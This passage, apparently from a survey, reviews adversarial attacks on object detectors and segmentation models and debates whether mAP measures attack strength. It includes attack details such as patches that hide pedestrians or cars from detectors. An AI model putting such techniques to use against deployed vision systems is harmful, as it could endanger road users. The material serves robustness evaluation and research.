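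The second surrogate, SSD, had the largest effect on efficiency. It cut the queries on GFL from 3,037 to 1,838 and lowered mAP on YOLOX from 0.31 to 0.23. Divide and conquer made less difference, lowering mAP by 0.02 on GFL and raising it by the same amount on YOLOX. On YOLOX the plain genetic algorithm was much worse than PRFA, even though it started from a surrogate's perturbation.

Much of GARSDC's advantage therefore comes from gradients on other detectors. Liang and colleagues suggest that the attack may have reduced ATSS's mAP to 0.04 because the starting perturbation transferred well. An attacker without suitable surrogates should expect results closer to those of PRFA.

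### EvoAttack and TM-EVO: hiding objects with small changes

*EvoAttack* (Chan and Cheng, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to remove every detection while changing the image as little as possible, so that developers can test a detector before deployment. The algorithm minimises a fitness score, which is the sum of the confidence scores of all detected objects.

If the fitness is the sum of all confidence scores above a cut-off of 0.7, two objects scored 0.90 and 0.75 give a fitness of 1.65. If the second score falls to 0.71, the fitness falls to 1.61. If it falls to 0.69, the object no longer counts and the fitness drops to 0.90. Unlike AP, this fitness also changes between jumps, so the search can favour changes that lower a score before it reaches the cut-off. But false detections raise the sum, so the search avoids creating them.

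EvoAttack keeps 16 images per round and changes only pixels inside the boxes found in the previous round. In one example of its settings, it starts by changing one pixel per object and adds another every 15 rounds. After 750 rounds it changes about 1% of each box at a time, or 320 pixels in a 160 by 200 box. It stops when no detections remain or after 2,000 rounds, by which time it may have used about 32,000 queries, eight times the limit for PRFA and GARSDC. Chan and Cheng accept the longer running time in exchange for smaller changes. Their later journal article, *Evoattack* (Chan and Cheng, 2025), applies the method to RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, with images for ground and aerial vehicles.

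McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, put the size of the change into the fitness itself. Their attack, TM-EVO, minimises

$$w_1M_1+w_2M_2+w_3M_3$$

$M_1$ is the average confidence of the objects, $M_2$ is the number of changed pixels divided by the number inside the original boxes, and $M_3$ is the Euclidean size of the change, scaled to be comparable. The weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If the fitness has not improved for ten rounds, TM-EVO raises $w_1$ and lowers the other two.

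The starting weights penalise pixel changes heavily. Suppose the average confidence is 0.95 and a trial lowers it to 0.85 by changing 2% of the pixels in the boxes. Ignoring $M_3$, the fitness rises from 0.095 to 0.103, so the clean image still scores better. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the fitness would fall from 0.190 to 0.186 and the trial would score better. TM-EVO also tries restoring some of the changed pixels, and keeps the restored version if the average confidence stays the same and the change becomes smaller.

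On DETR and Faster R-CNN, TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels than EvoAttack on average, in about the same running time. The Euclidean size of the change was 30.9% smaller on Faster R-CNN but 10.2% larger for DETR on driving images. The test used only ten images, with five runs of each attack per image and detector, so the averages may not hold more widely.

Neither attack uses mAP as its fitness function, and both are evaluated on perturbation size and running time. TM-EVO can succeed without lowering mAP. Its search stops once no object scores above 0.9, so two correct detections could fall from 0.97 and 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.88. If no false positive outranked them, AP would not change.

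### BlackCAtt: choosing the pixels first

BlackCAtt (*Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, December 2025) restricts the search to pixels that the detection depends on. These pixels form a minimal sufficient set, which still produces the detection when every other pixel is masked. The tool ReX finds such a set by covering parts of the image and observing how the detector responds. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that 62.45% of the sets were not fully inside the detected box, so PRFA and EvoAttack, which concentrate on the boxes, may miss useful pixels.

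Like the Evaporate Attack, BlackCAtt can work with boxes and labels alone, by adding noise to the chosen pixels. When the visible change was limited, its best version removed 32.67% of YOLO's detections, compared with 9.96% for noise placed around the edge of the box.

When confidence scores are available, BlackCAtt can also restrict another search. Square Attack alters nearly the whole image, a share of 0.987 on average. Confining it to the chosen pixels reduced this share to 0.072. Navaratnarajah and colleagues call the success rate similar, although it fell for all three goals:

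| Goal | Square Attack, success (%) | Restricted Square Attack, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| Change its label | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Add a false detection | 79.2 | 70.4 |

The restricted attack's success rate for removal fell modestly compared with the reduction in altered area, but the attack lost about three quarters of its successes at changing a label. PRFA's success rate for removal also fell, from 17.7% to 11.2%, when BlackCAtt restricted it in the same way.

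mAP is neither the fitness nor the yardstick here. Each search uses a loss for its own goal, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues report success rates and the size of the change. Their main tests use only images with a single detection, so they do not show how the restriction affects a ranking of many boxes.

The restriction also uses more queries than it saves on a single attack. Finding the pixels takes about 2,125 extra detector runs per image, whereas the unrestricted Square Attack needed 274 queries on average to remove a detection. An attacker can reuse the same pixels for all three goals, which spreads the extra runs over three attacks. The set of pixels may by itself be worth the extra runs to a developer who wants to know which parts of an image a detection depends on.

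## Does an objective closer to mAP make a stronger attack?

Most attacks described so far greatly lower mAP without optimising it. Cisse and colleagues expect more damage from a loss built on the metric, because an ordinary loss can improve while the metric stays the same. The opposing view is that a loss only helps if the attack can optimise it in the steps available, so the step size, starting point and amount of computation matter more. The GARSDC ablation doesn't clearly support either view, because a new starting point lowered mAP more than a new objective on one detector and less on the other.

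### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test of two objectives uses the same detector, images, perturbation budget and scoring protocol. Both attacks start from the same image and take the same number of steps or queries. A step size that suits one loss may work poorly for another, so the tester should tune it separately for each loss over the same list of values. Both attacks should also choose the final image by the same rule, because an attack that keeps the trial image with the lowest AP has used the metric, even if its loss does not include it.

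Li, Chen and Hu (2023) show in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* how much the step size can matter. Earlier evaluations had used steps as large as the whole budget. Li, Chen and Hu tried four sizes, and a quarter of the budget gave the strongest attack. A defence called AARD had a reported AP of 41.5% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under an attack on the classification loss, but its AP fell to 0.7% with the same budget and a smaller step.

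The number of steps can reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues ran three versions of TOG on COCO with a budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows mAP in percent:

| Objective | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 10 steps | YOLOv3, 1 step | YOLOv3, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
| Vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
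| Fabrication | 51.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 38.3 |

On both detectors, the vanishing loss is strongest after one step and the untargeted loss after ten, but this may not hold for other implementations. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for a different software framework, and their untargeted version left Faster R-CNN with 25.8%, whereas Chow and colleagues had reported 2.64% on VOC with a smaller budget. The datasets and model weights also differ, so the cause of this gap is unclear. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the mAP of COCO detectors under two iterative attacks at 0 to 20 steps, so its results don't rely on a single step count.

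One result in the survey may be evidence that an objective closer to mAP makes a stronger attack. EBAD, an attack designed for black-box detectors, left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 39.2% after one step and 41.2% after ten, even with access to YOLOv3's own gradients. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that EBAD's optimisation reduces accuracy rather than mAP. But they also observed that the average perturbation shrank from 10 brightness levels to about 5 over the steps, and this unused budget could explain the result without a mismatch between loss and metric.

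### Losses compared on robust detectors

Undefended detectors are a poor place to compare losses, because almost any loss brings their mAP close to zero. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, leaves more room for differences. Li, Chen and Hu attacked ordinary and adversarially trained detectors on VOC with 20 steps and a budget of 8 levels. One attack raised the classification loss and another the box-position loss, two options that *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* had already separated. A third raised both, with weights that depend on how many objects of each class the image contains. The figures are AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over classes:

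| Detector and training | Clean | Classification loss | Box loss | Both, weighted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial with robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| SSD, ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD, adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD, adversarial with robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |

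(The backbone is the part of the detector that extracts features from the image. The robust ones had adversarial training on image classification first.)

Attacks using the box loss and the classification loss look equally strong on the ordinary Faster R-CNN, but on the adversarially trained version the box-loss attack leaves twice as much AP as the classification-loss attack. This is likely because the box loss can rise without any box moving far enough to fail the IoU threshold.

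The combined loss covers labels, positions and class imbalance, so it includes more of what mAP measures than the classification loss does. It was slightly stronger on the adversarially trained SSDs, but two to three points weaker on the corresponding Faster R-CNNs. Similarly, Yahn and colleagues found that AFOG usually did more damage when it aimed for an empty list of detections than when it attacked labels and positions together. Covering more of what mAP measures therefore does not reliably strengthen an attack. However, none of these losses uses the ranking of detections, so the results don't show how well a smoothed AP would do.

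### Segmentation offers a cleaner comparison

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. Its usual metric, mean IoU (mIoU), resembles mAP in that evaluators compute it over a whole dataset. For each class $s$, they count the correctly labelled pixels ($TP_s$), the pixels wrongly given that class ($FP_s$) and the pixels of that class that the model missed ($FN_s$) in all images together. mIoU averages the resulting ratio over the $K$ classes. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, derive a bound on it that an attacker can compute one image at a time:

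$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_s\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_s\frac{TP_s}{N_s},\qquad N_s=TP_s+FN_s$$

Dropping $FP_s$ from the denominator can only raise the ratio, so the result is an upper bound on mIoU. This bound is a sum over correct pixels, and each pixel of class $s$ has the weight $1/N_s$ regardless of the predictions in other images. If the background covers 74% of all pixels and birds cover 1%, a bird pixel counts 74 times as much as a background pixel. Lowering the bound limits how high mIoU can be, which is the same kind of guarantee that Houdini gives for the task error.

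The attack still needs a smooth loss for each pixel, and ordinary cross-entropy has a weakness here. Its pull on the true class's raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. A pixel that the attack has already flipped, with $p=0.01$, pulls with a strength of 0.99, but a correct one with $p=0.9$ pulls with only 0.1. Croce and colleagues therefore use three other losses:

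- Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that the model already gets wrong.
- A class-weighted version of the masked loss multiplies each pixel's loss by $1/N_s$, with the counts taken from the training set.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions, pulls most on uncertain pixels. Its pull is 0.034 at $p=0.9$, 0.137 at 0.5 and 0.023 at 0.01.

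All three ran with the same optimiser for 300 steps. For one adversarially trained model on each of two datasets, the table gives mIoU in percent. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255:

| Dataset, budget | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | Masked, class-weighted | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 4 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| VOC, 8 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| VOC, 12 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
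| ADE20K, 4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| ADE20K, 8 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| ADE20K, 12 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The two masked losses differ only in the weights taken from the metric, so they offer the best-controlled comparison in this debate. Over six models and three budgets, the weighted loss gave the lower mIoU in 14 of 18 cases and tied in one. Pixel accuracy was always higher with the weighted loss, as expected, because it puts less weight on common pixels and more on rare ones. The difference in mIoU is also larger than the variation between runs. Over three seeds on VOC at 8 levels, mIoU averaged 40.8% with the unweighted loss and 38.1% with the weighted one, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2.

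The weighted loss was the weakest of the three losses on all three VOC models at the smallest budget, where an attacker most needs a better objective. Croce and colleagues conjecture that the mask causes this. With a small budget, flipped pixels stay close to the decision boundary, so they can flip back once the mask removes them from the loss. If so, this optimisation problem outweighed the advantage of the better weights.

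Their work on starting points also supports the second view. The attacks sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss, although a larger budget would eventually have reduced accuracy to zero. They therefore ran the first 90 steps with twice the permitted budget, the next 90 with one and a half times, and the last 120 with the permitted budget, projecting the image back within the new budget at each change. With the same total number of steps, this schedule beat both a fixed budget and three random restarts for almost every loss.

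### Two studies that disagree

*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) weights each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The weight falls gradually as the prediction gets worse. The earlier SegPGD attack uses one weight for correct pixels and another for wrong ones, so a pixel's weight jumps when its prediction flips between correct and wrong. After 100 steps on a DeepLabV3 model, PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%.

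When Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD for 300 steps, SegPGD gave the lower mIoU in 17 of 18 cases and tied in the other. With no published code to work from, they wrote their own versions and tuned the step size at two budgets. They describe CosPGD with a sigmoid, while the CosPGD paper uses a softmax. The two studies also used different models, so they do not establish which weighting is better, but they do show that details outside the main idea of a loss can reverse its ranking.

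### Keeping the worst result for each image

A tester does not have to choose one loss. Croce and colleagues run all three and keep the most damaging result, a method they call SEA (Segmentation Ensemble Attack). For pixel accuracy, they keep the image with the lowest accuracy. For mIoU, changing one image's result changes the pooled counts for every class it contains, so the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Trying every combination is not feasible, and they use a greedy search instead:

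1. Start with the single loss that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole dataset, and use its result for every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another loss's result if that lowers the dataset's mIoU.
3. Repeat until a full round brings no improvement, usually after five to ten rounds.

On VOC at 8 levels, SEA lowered mIoU to 34.6%, 3.8 points below the best single loss. The metric-based weights had gained only 2.2 points. SEA uses three times as many steps as one loss, but longer runs do not explain the gain, since going from 300 to 500 steps per run lowered mIoU by only about 0.1 points. Even without the class-weighted loss, combining the other two gave 35.2%, well below the 38.4% of the class-weighted loss alone. Most of the benefit came from having different attacks and using the metric to choose between them.

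In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on each image and found that none was best in every case. On one robust Cityscapes model, cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser reduced mIoU to 23.1%, lower than any of the other nine attacks. The four SEA losses reduced it to between 25.1% and 28.4%, and all ten attacks combined reduced it to 21.8%. This is surprising because cross-entropy is a weak loss, but the optimisers differed, and the version of SEA they tested did not include the class-weighted loss. These figures are averages of each image's mIoU, which Halmosi and colleagues used because they argue that pooled mIoU hides damage to small objects. How closely a loss matches mIoU therefore depends on which version of mIoU is reported.

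### What carries over to average precision

The greedy search carries over to detection with little change. Matching happens within each image, so switching one image's result does not change the true or false labels in the others. The tester can store the scores and labels and recompute pooled AP after every switch without running the detector again. This takes more computation than mIoU does, because the tester has to merge ranked lists instead of adding counts.

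Choosing the attack that gives the lowest AP on each image separately may not give the lowest AP when the images are pooled. Suppose images A and B contain one object each, and the detector finds the one in B with a score of 0.70. One attack on A leaves the true box at 0.40 and a false box at 0.60, which gives A an AP of 0.5. Another leaves the true box at 0.90 and adds false boxes at 0.85 and 0.80, which leaves A's AP at 1. The first attack is stronger on A alone, but the second gives the lower pooled AP, 0.75 compared with 0.833.

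The bound has a counterpart too. Precision is never above 1, so AP without interpolation is never above recall, and for $C$ classes with $N_c$ objects each

$$\mathrm{mAP}\le\frac1C\sum_c\frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

An attacker could use this as a vanishing attack that weights each object by $1/N_c$, which matches the extra weight mAP gives to objects of rare classes. With signed steps, the weights matter only in images that contain several classes.

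The detection bound misses more errors than the segmentation bound does. In segmentation, every pixel has one true class and one predicted class, so a false positive for one class is a missed pixel for another, and the bound still counts the error. A detector can predict boxes on the background and still find every object. If those boxes score higher than the correct ones, AP falls but the bound does not change. A detection objective closer to mAP would also need a term for false positives and their rank, and the segmentation results do not test either.

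### How a poor attack makes a model look robust

DDC-AT is a segmentation model trained on equal parts clean and adversarial images. Halmosi and colleagues attacked one version whose image-wise mIoU on clean Cityscapes images was 49.6%. DAG reduced this to 45.3% with a step size of 0.001, which would suggest a very robust model, and to 20.8% with a step size of 0.003. An attack that lowers the cosine similarity between the raw scores and the true labels reduced it to 0.6%, and the ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02%. Similarly, the box loss made the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN look more robust than it was.

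A weak attack can also rank models' robustness in the wrong order. Agnihotri and colleagues report that, under SegPGD, a PSPNet model appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps but less robust from five steps onwards.

Sometimes an objective is hard to optimise because part of the detector's own output function is flat. A sigmoid with an output of 0.999 has a slope of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 at an output of 0.5, so an attack on the final scores gets almost no gradient from the most confident boxes. In *ARMOR*, a defence for aerial detectors, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) let the attacker remove the output sigmoid for this reason. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so AP is the same with or without it, barring rounding. Two objectives can therefore be equally close to AP and still differ greatly in how easily an attack can optimise them.

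Two simple checks can expose a failing attack. First, mAP should fall close to zero when the budget is large enough. If it does not, the gradient is probably uninformative. Second, mAP should not rise with more steps, although it did with EBAD.

### A test that would decide the matter

In the segmentation results, weights taken from the metric usually help when everything else is equal, which supports a modest version of the first view. But the gain is only a few points, and a poor step size can weaken an attack by far more. The detector comparisons above involve ordinary task losses, so they cannot show whether an objective that includes the ranking would do better.

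A decisive test would compare the classification loss, a class-weighted version of it, Houdini with AP as the task error, and smoothed AP at several temperatures. It would use adversarially trained detectors, such as those of Li, Chen and Hu, at several small perturbation budgets. Each loss would get the same optimiser, starting images, number of steps and tuning effort, and would be run with several random seeds. The tester would then run the greedy search on pooled mAP twice, once with the AP-based losses and once with the same number of extra runs of the ordinary losses in their place. If the AP-based losses lowered mAP further both alone and in the combination, they would be worth their extra complexity. If they helped only alone, a tester could do as well by running several ordinary losses and using mAP to choose among the results.

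## Does a lower mAP show that the detector has failed?

The comparisons so far treat a lower mAP as a sign of greater damage. Several research groups dispute this, mostly because they study one harm, such as a driving system missing a pedestrian. They describe some attacks that cause the harm while AP stays high, and others that bring mAP close to zero while the detector still reports the pedestrian.

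### The case for mAP

Developers publish mAP for most detectors on the same few datasets, so readers can compare an attack's effect with reproducible figures. mAP also does not require choosing a score threshold. The studies below count detections or errors at thresholds of 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.99, so their counts cannot be compared with each other.

mAP also registers vanished objects, false alarms and misplaced boxes together, which is why *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* uses it as the main measure. The study compared four patches on a YOLOv5 ship detector and 100 radar images, with the miss rate (the share of real objects that the detector misses) and false positives per image alongside mAP:

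| Patch | mAP50 (%) | mAP over ten IoU thresholds (%) | Miss rate (%) | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 69.1 | 4.0 | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4 | 65.8 | 6.5 | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2 | 67.5 | 8.7 | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0 | 48.8 | 30.4 | 0.668 |
| AAP (the study's own) | 37.2 | 16.2 | 41.3 | 1.021 |

AdvPatch lowered mAP50 by 35% and the stricter average by 29%, so the surviving boxes still fitted their ships well. AAP lowered mAP50 by 62% and the stricter average by 77%, which suggests that it also displaced many of the surviving boxes. The miss rate and the false-positive count do not show this difference.

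Which attack looks stronger can also depend on the measure. RobustDPatch caused more misses than DPatch and almost three times as many false positives, but left a slightly higher mAP. With only 100 images, the two-point difference in mAP may be due to chance. It could also be real, because the misses and false positives are counted at one score threshold, while mAP is calculated from the whole ranking.

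### Low scores in the right order

*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019) rejects AP as a measure of attacks on face detectors. One objection is that AP stays the same when real faces fall below the detector's threshold but the ranking of candidates doesn't change, as in the earlier example of halved scores. The paper supports this objection only with a diagram of five candidates.

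Wang and colleagues provide measurements in their work on ARMOR, the defence for aerial detectors. They put adversarial patches on car roofs and recorded AP alongside mean confidence, the average score that the detector gives to the real cars. The table shows three versions of the detector, each facing a patch made specifically against it:

| Training | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | AP, clean | AP, attacked |
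|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With random patches, then blackened backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first detector's AP barely fell. But if the mean confidence is 0.14, at most 28% of the cars can score 0.50 or more, so a system using the usual threshold of 0.50 would miss most of them.

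In AP's defence, a lower threshold could recover the cars because they still outranked nearly everything else, but the operator would have to know about the attack, and a threshold low enough for attacked images might let in false alarms on clean ones. The test also put patches in every image. If only some images had contained them, the attacked cars would have been ranked together with false positives from clean images, and AP might have fallen further.

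Mean confidence can also be misleading. Under attack, the second detector's mean confidence on real cars was almost as high as full ARMOR's, but its AP was only 0.30 because training on blackened backgrounds had made it detect many nonexistent cars in ordinary images. The test set had only 63 images, but small variations between images can't explain differences this large.

### False alarms that spoil a hiding attack

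Yang and colleagues also object that AP can fall for a reason the attacker doesn't want. Their attacker wants the detector to report no faces, so the real faces and the patch must all score below 0.99. They paste one patch, about half as wide as the face, onto every face in the validation set of WIDER FACE, a large collection of face photographs. Their basic method, Patch-IoU, lowers the scores of candidates that overlap a real face with an IoU above 0.6. The resulting patches look like faces, and the detector often scores them above the real ones.

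The table shows precision and recall at a threshold of 0.99:

| Patch | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | $F_\beta$ with $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 22.5 | 0.266 |
| Random noise | 99.4 | 14.2 | 0.171 |
| Patch-IoU, started from noise | 7.3 | 1.4 | 0.017 |
| Patch-Combination | 98.7 | 5.4 | 0.067 |

Recall is low even without a patch because the threshold is strict and the full set includes many difficult faces. On the easiest subset, recall without a patch is 73.4%. The random patch lowers recall just by covering part of each face, so only the further drop from 14.2% measures the effect of an optimised pattern.

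Under Patch-IoU, more than nine in ten of the remaining detections are false. Yang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because their attacker wanted no detections. But for somebody who relies on the detector, a false face is also an error. A lower AP therefore does not prove that an attacker prevented all detections, but their objection does not show that the detector worked properly.

As a replacement for AP, they combine precision and recall at each score threshold:

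$$F_\beta=\frac{1+\beta^2}{\beta^2/\mathrm{precision}+1/\mathrm{recall}}$$

They plot $F_\beta$ against the threshold and measure the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. In their version, a small $\beta$ gives more weight to recall, the reverse of the usual convention. Unlike AP, the area shrinks when real faces lose confidence without changing places in the ranking. It also depends on the scale of the scores, which makes it less suitable for comparing different detectors.

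The new measure does not solve the problem of false faces, because false positives lower precision, which lowers $F_\beta$ and makes the attack look stronger. In the last column of the table, calculated from the other two, Patch-IoU looks stronger than Patch-Combination, although only Patch-Combination avoids creating false faces. Any other $\beta$ would give the same order at this threshold, because Patch-IoU has both lower precision and lower recall. Yang and colleagues' other suggestion, recall at a fixed high precision, fits their goal better.

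### Boxes that still cover part of a person

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mAP overstates the success of attacks on pedestrian detectors. If a patch leaves only a box around the top 45% of a person, the box's IoU with the full person is 0.45. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the evaluator records a missed person and a false positive. A patch can also split one detection into several partial boxes that are all below the threshold. In both cases mAP falls, but a car would still have a box to brake for. The paper defines attack success rate as the share of objects detected in the clean image that no longer have a matching box. This metric has the same problem because it uses the same IoU threshold.

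Their alternative is the practical attack success rate (PASR), the share of images in which at least one person is hidden. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's original box. Daedalus brought mAP to 0, but under this rule its tiny boxes would not hide an object they lie on.

Cao and colleagues compared their own attack, P³A, with earlier patches. The table gives results on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets:

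| Patch | mAP (%) | Attack success rate (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.5 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| CAP | 65.5 | 32.0 | 38.4 |
| P³A | 27.0 | 52.6 | 47.5 |

T-SEA's patch lowered mAP by 12 points more than CAP's, but its PASR was 12 points lower than CAP's and only 3 points above that of a random patch. mAP and PASR can therefore rank the same two patches in opposite orders. These results don't fairly compare the attack methods, because the two patches came from different surrogate detectors.

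Partial boxes may be only part of the reason, because attack success rate is measured per person and PASR per image. If each of four people in an image independently has a 10% chance of vanishing, the chance that at least one vanishes is 34%. This is probably why random patches have a higher PASR than attack success rate, even though PASR applies a stricter rule to each person. CAP's losses could also be spread over more images than T-SEA's. Reporting the share of people whom no box touches would separate the two explanations.

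PASR is also so strict about overlap that a person doesn't count as hidden if a predicted box around another pedestrian touches the edge of theirs, even if the detector has missed them completely. The assumption that a partial box is harmless depends on the rest of the driving system. If the system estimates distance from the height of a box, a box half as tall makes the person seem twice as far away.

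Cao and colleagues also filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a printed patch, and measured the longest unbroken period in which the person went undetected. P³A hid the person for 2.30 seconds, AdvPatch for 0.40 and T-SEA for 0.30, although T-SEA had lowered mAP much further than AdvPatch on all eight detectors in the digital tests. The gap between AdvPatch and T-SEA is only three video frames, so it is weak evidence about which patch works better on the road.

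### Wrong boxes in the usual number

Counting boxes can also understate the damage from an attack. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) shows this for EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief, all-or-nothing pulses. A ten-step PGD attack, limited to changes of 8 brightness levels, lowered the detector's mAP50 from 0.528 to 0.042, but the number of detections fell by only 29%. In one example, the detector reported five objects both before and after the attack, but all five boxes in the attacked image were wrong, so an alarm triggered by a drop in the number of detections would not have gone off.

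Kang and Baek measure this mismatch with the quality corruption index:

$$\mathrm{QCI}=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{attacked}}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{clean}}}\right)-\mathrm{DRR}$$

DRR is the percentage by which the number of detections falls. An index near zero means that accuracy and the number of detections fall together, and a large positive index means that many wrong detections remain. Budgets are in brightness levels:

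| Detector and attack | Budget | Detections removed (%) | Relative mAP drop (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 10 steps | 2 | 75.4 | 59.1 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 10 steps | 4 | 72.2 | 81.0 | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 10 steps | 8 | 29.0 | 92.0 | +63.0 |
| EMS-YOLO, APGD, 100 steps | 8 | 89.0 | 89.4 | +0.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, PGD, 10 steps | 8 | 99.6 | 95.9 | −3.7 |

The large mismatch appeared in only one of the four spiking detectors, EMS-YOLO, and it nearly disappeared under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Kang and Baek regard the mismatch as a property of the detector and argue that its gradients are informative. But their attack minimises the sum of all confidences, and any image within a budget of 2 is also within a budget of 8, so an attack that leaves more boxes at the larger budget has not minimised its loss well. Weak optimisation probably contributes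 to the mismatch, even if only EMS-YOLO produces so many wrong boxes as a result.

The index also combines two score thresholds, 0.25 for the count and 0.001 for mAP. At a budget of 2, many correct boxes may have fallen below 0.25 while still ranking high, which would explain the negative index. The count is also a net figure, so it stays the same if the detector misses ten more objects and adds ten false detections.

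Under the ten-step attack with a budget of 8, the fall in mAP showed a failure that the number of detections mostly did not. Kang and Baek tried to remove the perturbation by filtering the attacked images. The best filter raised mAP to 0.249, but it would have looked harmful if judged by the number of detections alone. All ten filters increased the share of detections lost, from 31.5% in the same test without filtering to between 58% and 75%.

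mAP does not distinguish an almost empty output from a full list of wrong boxes, however. The ten-step PGD attack and APGD lowered mAP by similar amounts, but only APGD removed enough boxes for an operator to notice easily.

### Measures for particular goals

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to hide specific cars and found AP and attack success rate hard to interpret for that purpose. They measured the average percentage by which a patch lowers a car's objectness score. On parked cars in a digital test, their best roof patch lowered the score by 88%, but a random pattern lowered it by 51%, so such a figure means little without a control. Ranking their patch designs by AP, which they report in a supplement, gives the same order.

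A detector can still find a car after the car's score falls sharply. If the score drops by 42%, from 0.95 to 0.55, the car is still detected at a threshold of 0.5. For printed patches, Du and colleagues therefore also measured the share of video frames in which the detector finds the car, both with the patch and without it. They plotted the ratio between the two shares over a range of thresholds, so readers can look up the result for the threshold their own system uses.

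Some attackers want to hide one class and leave the others detectable. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that recognise four types of drone from images of their radio signals. They report the AP of the hidden type separately from the mAP of the other three. In the white-box attack, the hidden type's AP fell to 0 on both YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, while the mAP of the others was 0.81 on YOLOv8 and 0.96 on YOLOv9. A single mAP over all four types would be 0.61 on YOLOv8 and 0.72 on YOLOv9. This would make the YOLOv8 attack look stronger, but the difference comes entirely from worse detection of the three types that the attacker didn't want to hide.

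Gazit and colleagues had no exact annotations for their live radio recordings, so they used miss rates at a threshold of 0.4 for these. At three metres, YOLOv5's miss rate rose during the attack from 1.7% to 100% for the hidden drone and from 3.6% to 6.8% for the others. With Faster R-CNN at the same distance, the miss rate for the others fell from 14.7% to 6.9%, so differences of a few points may reflect the recordings more than the attack.

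The most suitable measure depends on what the attacker or tester wants to know:

| Goal | Suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade detection in general | mAP | the score threshold in use, and which errors occurred |
| Hide objects, with false alarms allowed | miss rate at the threshold in use | false alarms |
| Hide objects without false alarms | miss rate together with false positives per image | how far scores lie from the threshold |
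| Leave no box on a person | share of people whom no box touches | false alarms elsewhere |
| Hide one class only | AP or miss rate for that class and for the rest | the score threshold, if AP is used |
| Create false objects | false positives per image | missed objects |
| Lower the score of a known object | mean confidence | whether the object disappears, and false alarms |

Attack success rate has no row because its definition varies between papers.

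### Matching the objective to the goal

An attack that minimises a smoothed AP can lower it by creating false positives, even when the goal is to hide objects without raising alarms. Patch-Combination avoids this by lowering the scores of candidates that score above 0.5 and overlap either a real face or the patch itself with an IoU above 0.3. Recall is 5.4% under Patch-Combination, compared with 1.4% under Patch-IoU, so avoiding false faces makes the attack less effective at hiding real ones.

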